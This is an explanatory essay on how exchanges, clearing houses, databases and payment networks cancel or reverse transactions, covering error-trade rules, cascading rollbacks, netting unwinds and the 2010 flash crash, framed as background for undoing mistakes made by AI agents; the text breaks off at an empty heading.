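# Cancelling and reversing transactions as a way to undo AI agents' errors

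## What it means to cancel a transaction

A reversal is any step that takes back the effect of a completed transaction, such as a shop's refund. A hub is a central body through which transactions pass, such as an exchange, a clearing house or a payment network. Hubs can often go further than a refund and declare a deal void, as if the two sides had never made it. US stock exchanges voided trades after the flash crash of May 2010, when share prices suddenly plunged and recovered, and the London Metal Exchange voided eight hours of nickel trades in March 2022. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would give a similar power to hubs for AI agents, which are AI systems that buy, book, sign or take other actions on someone's behalf with little supervision.

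AI agents act fast, so one mistaken order can become many completed deals before a person looks at any of them. They also build on each other's actions, so cancelling the first deal can remove what the later ones depend on.

Stock and futures exchanges have already faced both problems, and their rules specify who may undo which trades, and by when, so exchange trades are a good place to start.

### From order to finality

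Suppose a firm, A, uses software to sell a commodity on an exchange. The market price is $50 a unit, but a fault makes the software offer 1,000 units at $10 each.

Before a trade takes place, there is only an order, which is an instruction to trade if someone accepts the terms. If the exchange rejects a mistaken order, the mistake does almost no harm. *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a report by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, found that nearly all the exchanges answering its survey had some measure for preventing mistakes. For example, price limits automatically reject orders priced too far from the market, and other filters catch orders of unusual size.

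If the order gets through and another firm, B, accepts it, the exchange matches the two, which is called execution. A now owes B 1,000 units and B owes A $10,000, though neither has handed anything over. The exchange also publishes the price, so the error can now affect others besides A and B. Other traders act on the published price, as IOSCO pointed out, and it can trigger orders that were waiting for the market to reach a certain level.

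The next step is clearing. The CPMI, an international committee of central banks, defines it in *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems* as transmitting, reconciling and sometimes confirming transactions before settlement. In many markets a clearing house also becomes buyer to every seller and seller to every buyer, and so guarantees the trades. (Specialists call a clearing house in this role a central counterparty.) *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (Heilbron, 2024), a working paper from the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research, explains that two new contracts replace the one between A and B, one between A and the clearing house and one between the clearing house and B. Because these mirror each other, the clearing house neither gains nor loses when the price moves. It loses only if one side fails to pay. To protect itself, it collects collateral in advance,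 and as prices move it makes margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral from a trader whose position has lost value. Its members also pay into a shared default fund.

Cancellation becomes more awkward after this step. B now relies on the clearing house's guarantee rather than on A, a firm it may know nothing about, and voiding the trade removes that guarantee. Heilbron therefore sees mass cancellation as in tension with a main purpose of a clearing house, which is to ensure that contracts hold.

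At settlement, B receives the units and A receives the money. Most US securities have settled one business day after the trade since 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*. The transaction then reaches finality, the point after which nobody can reverse it. CPMI defines final settlement as an irrevocable and unconditional transfer, and calls it "a legally defined moment". Laws and rulebooks set that moment. For instance, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) require clearing houses to reach finality on the day intended for the transfer. Before finality, a transfer may be provisional, with one side keeping a legal right to revoke it.

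The reversal window, the period during which a reversal is possible, can end before settlement. On some exchanges, a trader has only minutes to request a reversal.

### Four ways to take something back

CME Group, which runs futures exchanges in the United States, gives traders eight minutes after a trade to phone its staff and request a review. The staff can also start a review themselves. They estimate the contract's value at the time of the trade, using information such as the last trade price or prices in related markets. Any trade within a "non-reviewable range" around that value stands, even if it was a mistake.

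If a trade's price is outside the range, the staff usually let the trade stand but adjust its price to the edge of the range. If the range for A's commodity ran $5 either side of $50, A's sale to B would go through at $45 instead of $10. Where an incident involves several parties, prices or contracts, the staff may instead cancel the trade, which voids it altogether. CME Group told its members in *Revisions to Rules 587, 588 and 622* (2010) that over several years it had moved from cancelling mistaken trades to adjusting their prices.

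Exchanges differ in how much freedom they have to cancel trades on their own. CME Group's staff decide at their own discretion whether to cancel a trade, and their decision is final. Under TSX's *Erroneous Trade & Trade Amendment Policy*, the Toronto Stock Exchange normally needs both parties' consent. It can cancel a trade without their consent only if a technical failure has seriously impaired trading and the Canadian investment regulator approves.

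A compensating action leaves the first transaction in place and offsets it with a new one. In the European repo market, dealers sell securities and agree to buy them back later. Their trade association's *Best practice recommendations for error trade cancellations* (ICMA, 2024) recommends that a dealer who makes a mistake on an automatic trading system immediately execute an opposite trade. Under the recommendations, cancellation should be exceptional and must happen before the date on which the securities first change hands. A repo that settles the same day can't meet that deadline, so the parties can only agree an equal and opposite deal.

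The price of that second deal determines who bears the loss from the error. If A buys 1,000 units back on the market at $50, it recovers its units but loses $40,000. If B agrees to sell them back at the original $10, as in a shop refund, A loses nothing and B gives up its bargain.

Rollback returns a computer system to an earlier saved state, but it changes only that system. A could restore its own database to the minute before the fault, and its records would again show 1,000 units in stock, but B would still own them. An exchange could erase B's purchase by rolling back its entire ledger, but that would also erase every sound trade made since the saved state.

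### One mistake and three firms

The case gets harder once B has acted on its purchase. Suppose B resells the 1,000 units to a third firm, C, at $48 before A reports the mistake.

If the hub cancels only the first trade, A gets its units back. B still owes C 1,000 units but no longer has any. It must buy them at $50 after selling them at $48, so it loses $2,000. If the price has risen to $60, it loses $12,000. Gary DeWaal, a lawyer at Katten, described the same problem in January 2023, after a glitch led the New York Stock Exchange to void trades in hundreds of securities. He said traders lose the trade at the bad price and are also stuck with later positions that make no sense without it.

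Cancelling both trades puts all three firms back where they began. Adjusting the price of the first trade to $45 leaves both trades in place. A loses $5,000, B gains $3,000, and C keeps what it bought. Here is each firm's gain or loss at two market prices, compared with never having traded.

| Remedy | Market price | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | −$40,000 | +$38,000 | +$2,000 |
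| None | $60 | −$50,000 | +$38,000 | +$12,000 |
| Cancel the first trade only | $50 | $0 | −$2,000 | +$2,000 |
| Cancel the first trade only | $60 | $0 | −$12,000 | +$12,000 |
| Cancel both trades | either | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Adjust the first price to $45 | $50 | −$5,000 | +$3,000 | +$2,000 |
| Adjust the first price to $45 | $60 | −$15,000 | +$3,000 | +$12,000 |

Every row adds up to zero, so someone else loses whatever A recovers. Three questions remain: who should bear the loss, how far down the chain a reversal must reach, and how people will behave once they expect reversals.

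**Who bears the loss.** B probably guessed that $10 was a mistake, so it has little reason to complain about losing the $38,000 windfall. It has more reason to complain about the $2,000, which it would never have lost if A's software had worked. Cancelling only the first trade also shifts the risk of further price rises from A to B, which would lose another $1,000 for every dollar the price rose. If the price is adjusted instead, A keeps that risk and B keeps its $3,000 whatever the market does next. But this result depends on what B did in the meantime. If B had resold at $42, an adjustment to $45 would have cost it $3,000. Adjusting the price also doesn't help a firm that meant to sell ten units but sold 1,000 at the proper price.

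A hub can also cancel a deal and make whoever made the error pay. Under CME Group's rules, whoever entered the bad order owes the realised losses of traders whose deals the exchange cancelled or repriced. B could claim its $2,000 from A. If B did nothing while the price rose to $60, it might not recover the other $10,000, because the rules exclude losses that a claimant could reasonably have avoided. B has five business days to file, and if A denies or ignores the claim, B must go to arbitration. The exchange owes nothing. Firms further from the error have a weaker claim, and IOSCO found it unclear how far third parties could obtain compensation at all.

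Cancelling both trades is a clean solution only if the chain stops at C. If C has already sold the units to a fourth firm, C is in the position B was in. If C has melted them down, there is nothing to return. The hub also needs knowledge of the later trades and authority over them, and it may have neither if B sold to C on another exchange or by private contract.

A clearing house can make an incomplete reversal worse. Before the cancellation, B's purchase and its sale offset each other, so a rise in the price cost it nothing. If only the purchase is cancelled, B still has to deliver the units it sold, and the clearing house will demand more margin as the price rises. B needs that cash at once, whatever it may later recover from A. It can buy units to cover its obligation, but that pushes the price up further, and other firms in the same position then face larger margin calls. This is a cascade,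 a failure that spreads because each affected party's response harms others. Heilbron draws a similar warning from the nickel case. If the party that loses a winning trade was relying on it as a hedge, cancellation may only shift the distress to that party, which may default instead.

If A could cancel mistaken transactions for free, it would have little reason to pay for better testing. Economists call this moral hazard: taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. According to IOSCO, some exchanges let mistaken trades stand so that traders take care with their own orders. CME Group's liability rule also encourages care, as does the $1,000 fee it charges for each order that leads to a cancellation or adjustment.

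Hubs may also be tempted to take less care. A clearing house normally puts some of its own capital at risk if a member defaults, which gives it a reason to monitor its members' financial soundness. Heilbron argues that a power to cancel trades weakens that reason, because cancellation can prevent the default before the clearing house loses any money.

Cancelling trades also affects firms that did nothing wrong. A buyer who steps in when a price collapses takes a risk in the hope of a profit, and helps to stop the fall. If the hub may later cancel the profitable purchases but not the others, buyers have less reason to step in. The size of this effect is an empirical question, and probably depends on how well traders can predict what the hub will do. IOSCO warned that when traders can't be sure, their reactions may add to the volatility, and intermediaries may charge more to cover the uncertainty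 about whether trades are final.

Traders who expect reversals are also more likely to claim falsely that a trade they regret was a mistake. ICMA would therefore allow cancellation only for faulty execution, such as an order with too many zeroes, and never for a poor trading decision.

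## Undoing chained transactions in computing and banking, 1975–2012

By the mid-1970s, programmers were studying reversals that spread from one transaction to others. Central bankers were studying them by the 1980s, when electronic networks carried huge sums between banks every day. The two fields settled on much the same two solutions. One is to let nobody rely on a transaction until it is safe from reversal. The other is to let the transaction stand and make up for it with a new one.

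### The domino effect

Rollback works well for a program running alone. If the program saves its state regularly, a fault erases only the work done since the last save.

Programs that exchange messages are harder to restore, because their records have to agree. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* that if one program goes back to a moment before it sent a message, the program that received the message must go back too. Otherwise the receiver's records will show a message that the first program has no record of sending. The second rollback may undo other messages that the receiver had sent, and so force a third rollback.

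Suppose a sales program saves its state at 9:00, 10:00 and 11:00, and a stock program saves its own at 9:00, 9:30 and 10:30. They exchange messages all morning, and the sales program fails at 11:15.

| Step | Program restored | Back to | Message it has now never sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sales | 11:00 | The 11:05 message to stock |
| 2 | Stock | 10:30 | The 10:45 message to sales |
| 3 | Sales | 10:00 | The 10:15 message to stock |
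| 4 | Stock | 9:30 | The 9:45 message to sales |
| 5 | Sales | 9:00 | The 9:15 message to stock |
| 6 | Stock | 9:00 | None |

A single fault can make two interacting programs lose a whole morning's work, even if they have saved their states four times between them since 9:00. The computer scientist Brian Randell called this the domino effect in a 1975 paper. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) describes it as the danger that a single error could make several interacting programs lose all their ability to recover.

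How far a rollback spreads depends on which programs sent messages to which others and when, and a trivial fault can do as much damage as a serious one. *Reliability Issues in Computing System Design* (Randell, Lee and Treleaven, 1978) illustrates this with a diagram of three running programs, each with several saved states. If the first program fails, it goes back to its latest saved state and the others carry on. If the second fails, both it and the first go back. If the third fails, all three go back to the start.

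Saving programs' states more often doesn't help unless the saved states are consistent with each other. Randell's remedy was what he called a conversation. Programs save their states before they start exchanging messages, and none can leave the exchange until all are ready. If one fails, they all return to the point where the conversation began, while programs outside it carry on. But the fastest program has to wait for the slowest.

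Another method is to log every message. A program that crashes can then restart from an old saved state and replay the log until it catches up, so other programs don't have to go back. This suits crashes better than mistakes, because replaying a message that contained an error will reproduce the error. Randell and colleagues noted a similar limit in databases that rerun users' requests after a rollback. Rerunning them assumes that the requests didn't cause the fault and that users didn't base them on wrong information from the database.

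Saving and logging can't bring back something that has left the computer. Elnozahy and colleagues give the example of a cash machine, which can't recover the money it has paid out. The system must hold back the cash until it has made sure that no later failure can erase the work that led to the payment, which makes the customer wait a little longer.

### Cascading aborts

Databases have a similar problem when many users share the same records. A database transaction is a group of changes that must all take effect together or not at all. The database can abort a transaction and erase its changes until the transaction commits, which makes them permanent.

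Suppose one transaction adds $5,000 to a customer's balance. A second reads the new balance and approves a loan, and a third adds the loan to the bank's total lending. If the first transaction aborts, the second has relied on a balance that was $5,000 too high. The database must then abort the second transaction, and then the third, which is called a cascading abort.

Most databases prevent this by hiding unfinished work. A transaction locks each record it changes, and any other transaction that needs the record waits until the first one commits or aborts. An abort then affects no other transaction, because none has read the uncommitted changes.

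The wait hardly matters if a transaction takes a few milliseconds, but if it takes three hours, everyone who needs one of its records may have to wait that long. Two transactions can also each hold a record that the other needs, and then neither can continue until the database aborts one of them.

An exchange could copy this method only by hiding every trade, and barring the buyer from reselling, until the reversal window closed. Even with an eight-minute window like CME Group's, that would defeat much of the purpose of a market, because traders need to see current prices and be able to sell what they have just bought.

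### Sagas

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a series of short ones, called a saga. Each step commits as soon as it finishes, so other users don't have to wait for the whole series. But the designer must supply a compensating transaction for each step that might need undoing. The database then guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensating transactions make up for the steps already taken.

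For instance, a travel agency's saga might reserve a seat on a flight, reserve a hotel room, and then charge the customer's card. Both reservations take effect before the charge, so if the bank declines the card, the software works backwards, cancelling the room and then the seat. The agency's records still show both bookings, followed by both cancellations.

In the meantime, other people could see the bookings and act on them. Someone who wanted the last seat may have found the flight full and taken a train. The airline may have raised its fares because the flight was selling well. Cancelling the seat doesn't reverse either decision, and the saga has no step for finding the people affected. The compensation can also be incomplete, for example if the hotel keeps a deposit, or it can fail. If the hotel's booking system is down, the software has to keep trying to cancel, and the room stays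 reserved until it succeeds.

Sagas therefore avoid the wait but lose the protection it provided. Randell and colleagues had already pointed out how hard it is to compensate for an error once others have acted on it. In their example, a stock-control system receives a false report that some items have left the warehouse. A second message, recording the arrival of replacements, would correct the count, but it wouldn't cancel any order for more stock that the system had already placed because of the false report. They called the design of good compensation for complex systems an immense problem with no obvious general solution. Nobody expected people who compensated by hand to find every effect of an error.

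Some people and programs that see a wrong figure need no correction because they don't rely on it. Randell and colleagues gave the example of a program that only monitors another's progress. So in principle, a compensating action has to reach only those that acted on the mistake. To find them, someone needs a full record of what went in and out of the system, and has to understand what people did with the information outside it.

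### Unwinding a day's payments

US electronic networks moved over $640 billion on an average day in 1984, according to the economist Mengle. Two networks, Fedwire and CHIPS, dominated large payments. *Settlement Risk in Large Value Payments Systems* (1997) contrasts how they settled. Each Fedwire payment is final as soon as the instruction arrives, provided the sender has the funds. CHIPS, a private network, used netting. Banks sent each other payment messages all day, and at the end of the day each bank paid or received only the difference between what it had sent and what others had sent it.

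Netting cut the value of settlement payments by 80% or more in some cases, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Report of the Committee on Interbank Netting Schemes* (1990). But none of the day's payments was final until every bank had paid its net debt. If one bank couldn't pay, the rules allowed an unwind, in which the network deleted all payments to and from that bank and recalculated what the other banks owed.

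In a hypothetical example, North Bank sends East Bank $100 million during the day, East sends South Bank $80 million, and South sends North $30 million. North then fails to pay at the end of the day.

| Bank | Net position at day's end | After deleting North's payments | After deleting East's too |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Owes $70m | Out | Out |
| East | Receives $20m | Owes $80m | Out |
| South | Receives $50m | Receives $80m | $0 |

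East expected to receive $20 million and now has to find $80 million within hours. If it has only $60 million available, the network must delete East's payments as well. South then receives nothing, even though North never sent it any money.

Banks are worse off if customers have already spent the money. Competition had led banks on CHIPS to let customers use incoming payments at once, before settlement. If South's customer has withdrawn the $80 million that East sent, South must recover it from the customer or bear the loss.

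The economist David Humphrey tested how far such a chain could run in *Payments Finality and Risk of Settlement Failure* (1986). Using records of actual CHIPS payments, he assumed that one large bank couldn't settle and simulated the unwind. If this left another bank with a shortfall larger than its capital, he assumed it failed too, deleted its payments and recalculated. By the end, more than a third of the banks on the network had failed, and roughly a third of the day's payments by value had been deleted.

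Those figures depend on harsh assumptions. A shortfall may not become a loss, since the bank may recover money from its customers or from the failed bank's estate. A bank short of cash at six in the evening can also borrow, perhaps from the central bank. But a mechanical recalculation leaves out panic. In a real crisis, sound banks might stop sending payments to any bank they suspected would fail next. CHIPS never had to carry out an unwind, so no real case shows which of these effects would have been larger.

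Later simulations by Angelini, Maresca and Russo (1996) of Italy's netting system, and by Northcott (2002) of a Canadian one, found much less contagion. These results don't prove Humphrey wrong about CHIPS, because the outcome depends heavily on how much banks owe each other compared with the capital and cash they hold. If East had $90 million to hand instead of $60 million, the chain in the example would stop at the first step.

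### Making payments final

A committee of central banks from the Group of Ten countries produced the 1990 report on netting, usually called the Lamfalussy report after the committee's chairman. The committee was worried about payment systems that pass exposures suddenly or unexpectedly from one bank to another, because this makes the exposures harder for everyone to manage. An unwind passes on exposures in this way, leaving sound banks with new debts at the end of the day, when they have the least time to raise cash.

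The committee set six minimum standards. The fourth required a netting system to be able to complete the day's settlement even if the bank with the largest net debt couldn't pay. In the example, the system would have to find North's $70 million elsewhere, and then it wouldn't need to delete anything.

To cover the loss when a bank failed, a network could cap how much each bank might owe and demand collateral for that amount, or it could make the surviving banks share the loss. The Bank for International Settlements committee thought collateral somewhat safer, but it ties up assets that banks could use for other things. Sharing losses leaves those assets free and gives banks a reason to control their dealings with each other. However, a bank may have to pay for the failure of another it had hardly dealt with, depending on the formula.

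The US Federal Reserve proposed minimum standards for private networks handling large dollar payments in the Federal Register (1994), based on the committee's own standards. CHIPS had procedures by January 1997 to cover the failure of its two largest participants at once, according to *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital*.

The more drastic remedy was to stop netting and settle every payment separately and at once, as Fedwire did. The receiving bank then gets money at the central bank with each payment, so there is nothing to unwind. The economists Kahn and Roberds describe how central banks introduced or improved such systems alongside the caps and collateral.

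But each sender must then have the full amount available when it pays, and payments may have to wait until it does. In the example, East would need $80 million to pay South if North's payment hadn't yet arrived, whereas under netting it needed nothing. Central banks often lend banks the money for a few hours to keep payments moving. The IMF (1997) pointed out that if the central bank takes no collateral for these loans, it bears the risk that the borrower fails.

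Finality also required changes in the law, because a bankruptcy court could reverse payments that a payment network had treated as settled. Some countries had a "zero-hour" rule, which cancelled a failed bank's transactions back to midnight at the start of the day it closed. A bank could receive a payment from another bank at nine in the morning, pass the money on at ten and learn in the afternoon that the other bank had failed and its payment had no legal effect.

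In some countries a liquidator could also enforce the contracts that favoured a failed bank and repudiate the others. Suppose the failed bank had one contract with a trading partner worth $10 million to it, and another that would cost it $8 million. If the law recognised netting, the partner would owe $2 million. Otherwise the liquidator could demand the $10 million, repudiate the other contract and leave the partner to claim its $8 million alongside the other creditors. The committee warned that netting without a sound legal basis could leave banks with exposures many times larger than they expected, and so make further failures more likely.

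The European Union dealt with both problems in its Settlement Finality Directive of 1998. Under the directive, a payment order that enters a protected system before the sender's insolvency proceedings begin remains binding. The proceedings can't take effect from an earlier hour, and courts can't unwind the netting. Each system must also define the moment after which nobody can revoke an order.

In 2012 the international committees of central banks and securities regulators extended the idea to clearing houses and other hubs in their *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. Under Principle 8, operators should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day payment is due, and during the day where necessary or preferable. They should also specify when participants can no longer revoke an unsettled instruction.

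These protections can make banks careless. The Lamfalussy committee feared that banks would expect central banks to rescue a large payment network, and so would build networks with too few safeguards. An unwind at least put some of the loss on banks that had accepted payments from the failed one, which gave them a reason to be careful about whose payments they accepted. In the 1980s, some economists wanted finality rules to encourage such care more directly. The rules would fix in advance which bank would bear the loss if a sender failed, giving that bank a reason to limit the risk.

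### How a mistaken trade differs

The case against unwinding payments applies only partly to mistaken trades. An unwind deletes correct payments only because one bank can't pay what it owes. If somebody else covers the debt, the payments can stand without harming anyone further down the chain. But letting a mistaken trade stand does harm. It may bankrupt the firm that made it, and that firm's creditors then lose money too. Failures can therefore spread whether or not the exchange cancels the trade.

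An unwind also removes every payment a bank sent or received that day, after others have relied on those payments for hours. An exchange that cancels one trade within a few minutes disturbs far fewer people. Similarly, in the earlier example, if the sales program had failed at 11:04, before it sent the 11:05 message, it would have lost four minutes of work and the stock program would have lost nothing. An exchange that cancels thousands of trades at the end of the day is much closer to a bank unwind.

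A bank that receives an ordinary payment cannot tell that the network will delete it that evening. A buyer who pays a suspiciously low price, by contrast, has some warning not to resell until the reversal window closes. But anyone who buys from that person at close to the market price has no such warning.

Under the Settlement Finality Directive, a person who loses money through fraud or a technical error may still claim it back, as long as the claim doesn't revoke the original order or unwind the netting. For example, if a bank accidentally sends $1 million twice, the second payment stays final, and the recipient returns the money in a separate payment.

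## Error-trade rules and the flash crash, 2005–2010

Buyers can tell whether a low price puts their trade at risk of cancellation only if they know how low it must be before the exchange may cancel. In the 2000s most futures exchanges set that limit in advance. US stock exchanges did so only partly, and on 6 May 2010 traders had to wait at least an hour to learn which of their trades would stand.

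### What exchanges wanted from their rules

In 2005 IOSCO defined an error trade as any trade executed by mistake, whether because of a trader's error or a malfunction in the trading system. Exchanges had dealt with several large ones in the years before. In May 2001 a dealer in London entered orders for nearly £300 million of shares, apparently intending £3 million. The orders led to several thousand trades, and the FTSE 100 index of London shares fell almost 2.5% during the closing auction.

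In December 2003, a software problem caused one customer's orders for shares in Corinthian Colleges to get caught in a loop and go out to several markets. Nasdaq stopped trading in the shares for about an hour and cancelled every trade reported to it from the previous 12 minutes. Other markets also cancelled trades.

Earlier that year, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, now part of CME Group, had a problem with stop orders, which are instructions to trade once the price reaches a certain level. When the price of a share-index future dipped, it triggered a stop order to sell, which pushed the price down and triggered the next. The exchange voided some 600 trades. A month later it introduced a mechanism called stop logic to interrupt such runs. Stop logic played a part in the events of 2010.

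Exchanges had two conflicting aims when deciding whether to cancel error trades. They wanted published prices to be accurate, because a false price can distort the valuation of mutual funds and prompt margin calls, but they also wanted traders to be able to rely on completed trades. IOSCO accepted that exchanges could reasonably weigh these aims differently, so it didn't recommend a single rule for which trades to cancel.

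Its recommendations were mostly procedural. An exchange should consider adopting a policy on error trades, publish it, and set explicit deadlines for each step. It should announce important cancellations and be ready to share information with other markets, because cancelling a large trade in a stock can also move the price of options on that stock. Supervisors should check whether repeated "errors" are attempts at manipulation.

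IOSCO left open whether an exchange should announce that a trade is under review. Without an announcement, other traders keep relying on the price of a trade that may soon be cancelled, but an announcement may lead them to rush to protect themselves against a cancellation that never happens. Exchanges had adopted different practices.

### The no-bust range

Most futures exchanges had a price range within which trades would not be cancelled, like CME Group's non-reviewable range. This is generally called a no-bust range, because "busting" a trade is slang for cancelling it.

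In July 2003, a future based on the Dow Jones share index suddenly fell from 9,058 to 8,474 on the Chicago Board of Trade. The exchange applied a 40-point range and disallowed only the trades below 9,018, so someone who had bought at 9,020 kept the purchase, while someone who had bought at 9,010 lost it.

A trader who knows the range can act without waiting to hear from the exchange. The buyer at 9,020 could safely resell or take an offsetting position elsewhere, while the buyer at 9,010 knew that the purchase was in doubt and could hold off on doing either.

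A narrow range lets an exchange cancel more mistaken trades, but it also exposes more genuine trades to cancellation, especially in products with volatile prices. Widening the range protects more trades and makes careless traders bear the losses from larger mistakes. Some exchanges could also cancel a trade inside the range if their own system had caused it or both parties agreed, or refuse to cancel one outside it if they suspected that somebody was abusing the policy.

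### The US rules of 2009

Shares in one American company trade on many exchanges, and until October 2009 each exchange had its own rule for cancelling trades. Some used a fixed percentage threshold, others relied on an official's judgement, and their deadlines differed. Two traders who made the same mistake at the same moment could therefore get different results if their orders had gone to different exchanges.

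The SEC (2009), which regulates US securities markets, gave an example of how an error could spread from one market to another. A share last traded at $20, and a faulty computer at one firm starts buying it on several exchanges at more than $50. Other firms' automated systems follow, and mistaken trades soon occur across the markets. The turbulent markets of autumn 2008 had produced many more mistaken trades than usual, which made the differences between the exchanges' rules harder to ignore.

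Under the common rules that took effect on 5 October 2009, an exchange compared each disputed trade with a reference price, usually the last price at which the share had traded on any exchange. It could consider cancelling the trade only if the difference exceeded a threshold:

| Share price | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Under $25 | 10% |
| $25 to $50 | 5% |
| Over $50 | 3% |

For a $40 share, a sale at $39 would stand, but a sale at $30 might not. A review generally had to begin within 30 minutes of the trade and finish within another 30. If an event affected five or more securities, the threshold was 10% regardless of the share price, as the SEC (2010) explained in an order the following year.

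As with a no-bust range, a trade inside these thresholds was safe. But the exchanges didn't have to cancel every trade outside them, because they could choose a higher threshold for a particular event and let more trades stand. In an event affecting many shares, a buyer who paid 8% below the reference price knew that the purchase was safe, while a buyer who paid 30% below didn't know whether it would stand. This uncertainty hardly mattered when one firm mistyped one order, because an official would normally settle the question within the hour, but it mattered much more when thousands of trades went wrong together.

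### Shares for a cent

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began using a computer program to sell $4.1 billion of futures on the S&P 500 share index. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. The CFTC, which regulates US futures markets, investigated with the SEC, and their staffs' report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), describes what followed. The futures fell sharply, and shares fell with them. At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism called stop logic paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Their price then began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling.

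Prices kept falling because liquidity providers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell so that others can trade at once, had pulled back. Suppose the best offer to buy a share is normally $49.95, with others at $49.90 and $49.85. A market order to sell, which accepts the best price available, will get roughly $49.95. If all those buyers withdraw, the best price available may be one cent.

Some liquidity providers, called market makers, had a duty to keep offers to buy and sell in the market at all times. When they wanted to stop trading, they met this duty with "stub quotes", offers at prices so far from the market that they expected nobody to accept them. On 6 May, market orders and many small investors' stop-loss orders (stop orders meant to limit a loss) reached these quotes. Some shares sold for a penny or less because of stub quotes to buy, and others sold for as much as $100,000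 because of stub quotes to sell.

Shares in Accenture, a large consulting firm, fell to one cent at 2:47:54, according to *"Flash Crash" on May 6, 2010* (2011), an article in the *Review of Futures Markets*. By then the index futures had been recovering for more than two minutes.

The exchanges treated these trades as errors because of their prices alone, which made them unlike most of the errors in IOSCO's survey. The sellers had asked for the best price available and received it. Nobody had typed an extra zero, and Nasdaq reported no technical problem of its own that afternoon.

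### Choosing 60%

After the stock market closed, officials from the exchanges and from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, agreed on a common standard. They would cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price 60% or more away from the last trade at or before 2:40. Nasdaq's notice, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *NASDAQ Cancels Trades On 296 Companies* (2010), cited a rule that let the exchange cancel trades without a trader's request or a buyer's consent.

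The staff report put the total at over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Many of the trades came from small investors' orders, and many of the securities were exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of investments that trade like shares. Several options exchanges did not decide until the next day to cancel some of that afternoon's trades, according to testimony by the SEC's chairman. Anyone who had combined shares with options therefore had to wait overnight to learn what they held.

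The cancelled trades were a small part of the afternoon's trading. About two billion shares traded in those 20 minutes, over 98% of them within 10% of the 2:40 price. Under the 2009 rules, the exchanges could have cancelled all the trades further from that price, which involved fewer than 40 million shares, but they cancelled only the most extreme. *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures trade publication FOW, noted that many more trades at badly depressed prices were not cancelled.

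The delay came from choosing the percentage. BATS, one of the exchanges, told the SEC that agreeing on the 2:40 reference price did not contribute to it. The SEC criticised the exchanges for a process that traders couldn't follow, and in September 2010 it approved new rules that fixed the percentage in advance for many such events.

### Two trades near the line

In a hypothetical case, a share trades at $50 just before 2:40, falls, and returns to $50 by 3:00. During the fall, one buyer pays $20.50 a share for 1,000 shares, 59% below the $50 reference price. Another pays $19.50 a share for 1,000 shares, 61% below it.

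The first buyer keeps the shares and gains $29,500, while the second has to give them back and gains nothing. The sellers' results are just as odd, because the one who got the worse price ends up better off. The one who sold at $20.50 loses $29,500, and the one who sold at $19.50 loses nothing.

Any fixed threshold produces a jump like this, but its size depends on where the threshold is set. The table shows what buyers of 1,000 shares would have gained under the 60% threshold and under a 10% threshold, the lowest the rules then allowed for such an event.

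| Price paid | Distance below $50 | Gain with a 60% line | Gain with a 10% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45.50 | 9% | $4,500 | $4,500 |
| $44.50 | 11% | $5,500 | $0 |
| $20.50 | 59% | $29,500 | $0 |
| $19.50 | 61% | $0 | $0 |

A buyer whose trade falls just outside a 10% line could lose at most about $5 a share, compared with about $30 for a 60% line. But the 60% line lets far more purchases stand, including those of people who bought at 20% or 30% below and so helped to stop the fall. This comes at the expense of the people who sold to them.

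Adjusting prices would remove the jump. If the exchange had moved the second buyer's price to the edge of the range, that buyer would have paid $20 a share and gained $30,000, much the same as the first. Four of the nine people and organisations that wrote to the SEC about the new rules wanted exchanges to adjust prices instead of cancelling trades. They were mainly concerned, though, about how cancellation affects a trader with a hedge, a second position taken to offset the risk of the first.

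### Did fear of cancellation drive buyers away?

A liquidity provider often doesn't want to bet on the direction of the market. It might buy $1 million of shares from anxious sellers and sell $1 million of index futures at the same moment, so that a rise or fall in the whole market costs it little. If the stock exchange then cancels the purchase, the futures sale still stands, because it took place on a different exchange under different rules. A 5% rise in the market would then cost the firm $50,000, with no gain on the shares to offset it.

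Firms told the investigators that many of their trading systems had stopped automatically on 6 May 2010 when prices moved past preset limits, and that people then had to decide whether to restart them. They asked themselves whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, how much they stood to lose, and whether their systems could cope with the volume. They also considered that exchanges might cancel trades and leave them holding one side of a position. Some feared a catastrophe had happened that they hadn't yet heard about. Some firms then offered worse prices or traded less, and a significant number withdrew completely.

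The exchanges later cancelled only trades at extreme prices, so most hedges were never at risk. But at 2:46 p.m. nobody could know where the exchanges would set the threshold. It might have been 10%, so a firm that had bought at 15% below the last price had reason to worry that its purchase would be cancelled.

These interviews are good evidence that the worry existed, because the firms knew their own reasons best and the rules then in force made the worry sensible. They are much weaker evidence of how much it mattered. The staff reported it as one consideration among several and did not estimate its importance. The firms were also interviewed after the exchanges had cancelled the trades, when the danger would have seemed more obvious than it had at the time. And a firm that had abandoned the market at the worst moment might have preferred to talk about unclear exchange rules rather than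 its own fear.

In many cases, falling prices caused firms' computers to stop trading before anyone had weighed the risk of cancellation. Clearer cancellation rules might have brought those firms back sooner, but they wouldn't have prevented the first pause.

The futures market is a rough comparison, because CME Group mostly adjusted prices instead of cancelling trades, so both sides of a hedge stayed in place. Yet at the low point, offers to buy the index future had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level. So buyers can disappear even where they have less reason to fear cancellation. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because the futures market took the first wave of selling and differed from the stock market in other ways. Measuring the effect of cancellation rules properly would require similar shares falling at the same time under different rules, but on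 6 May all the stock exchanges applied the same one.

Fear that their trades would be cancelled probably kept some firms out of the market longer. It is unknown whether their earlier return would have kept many of the 20,000 trades from being cancelled.

### Should careless sellers get their money back?

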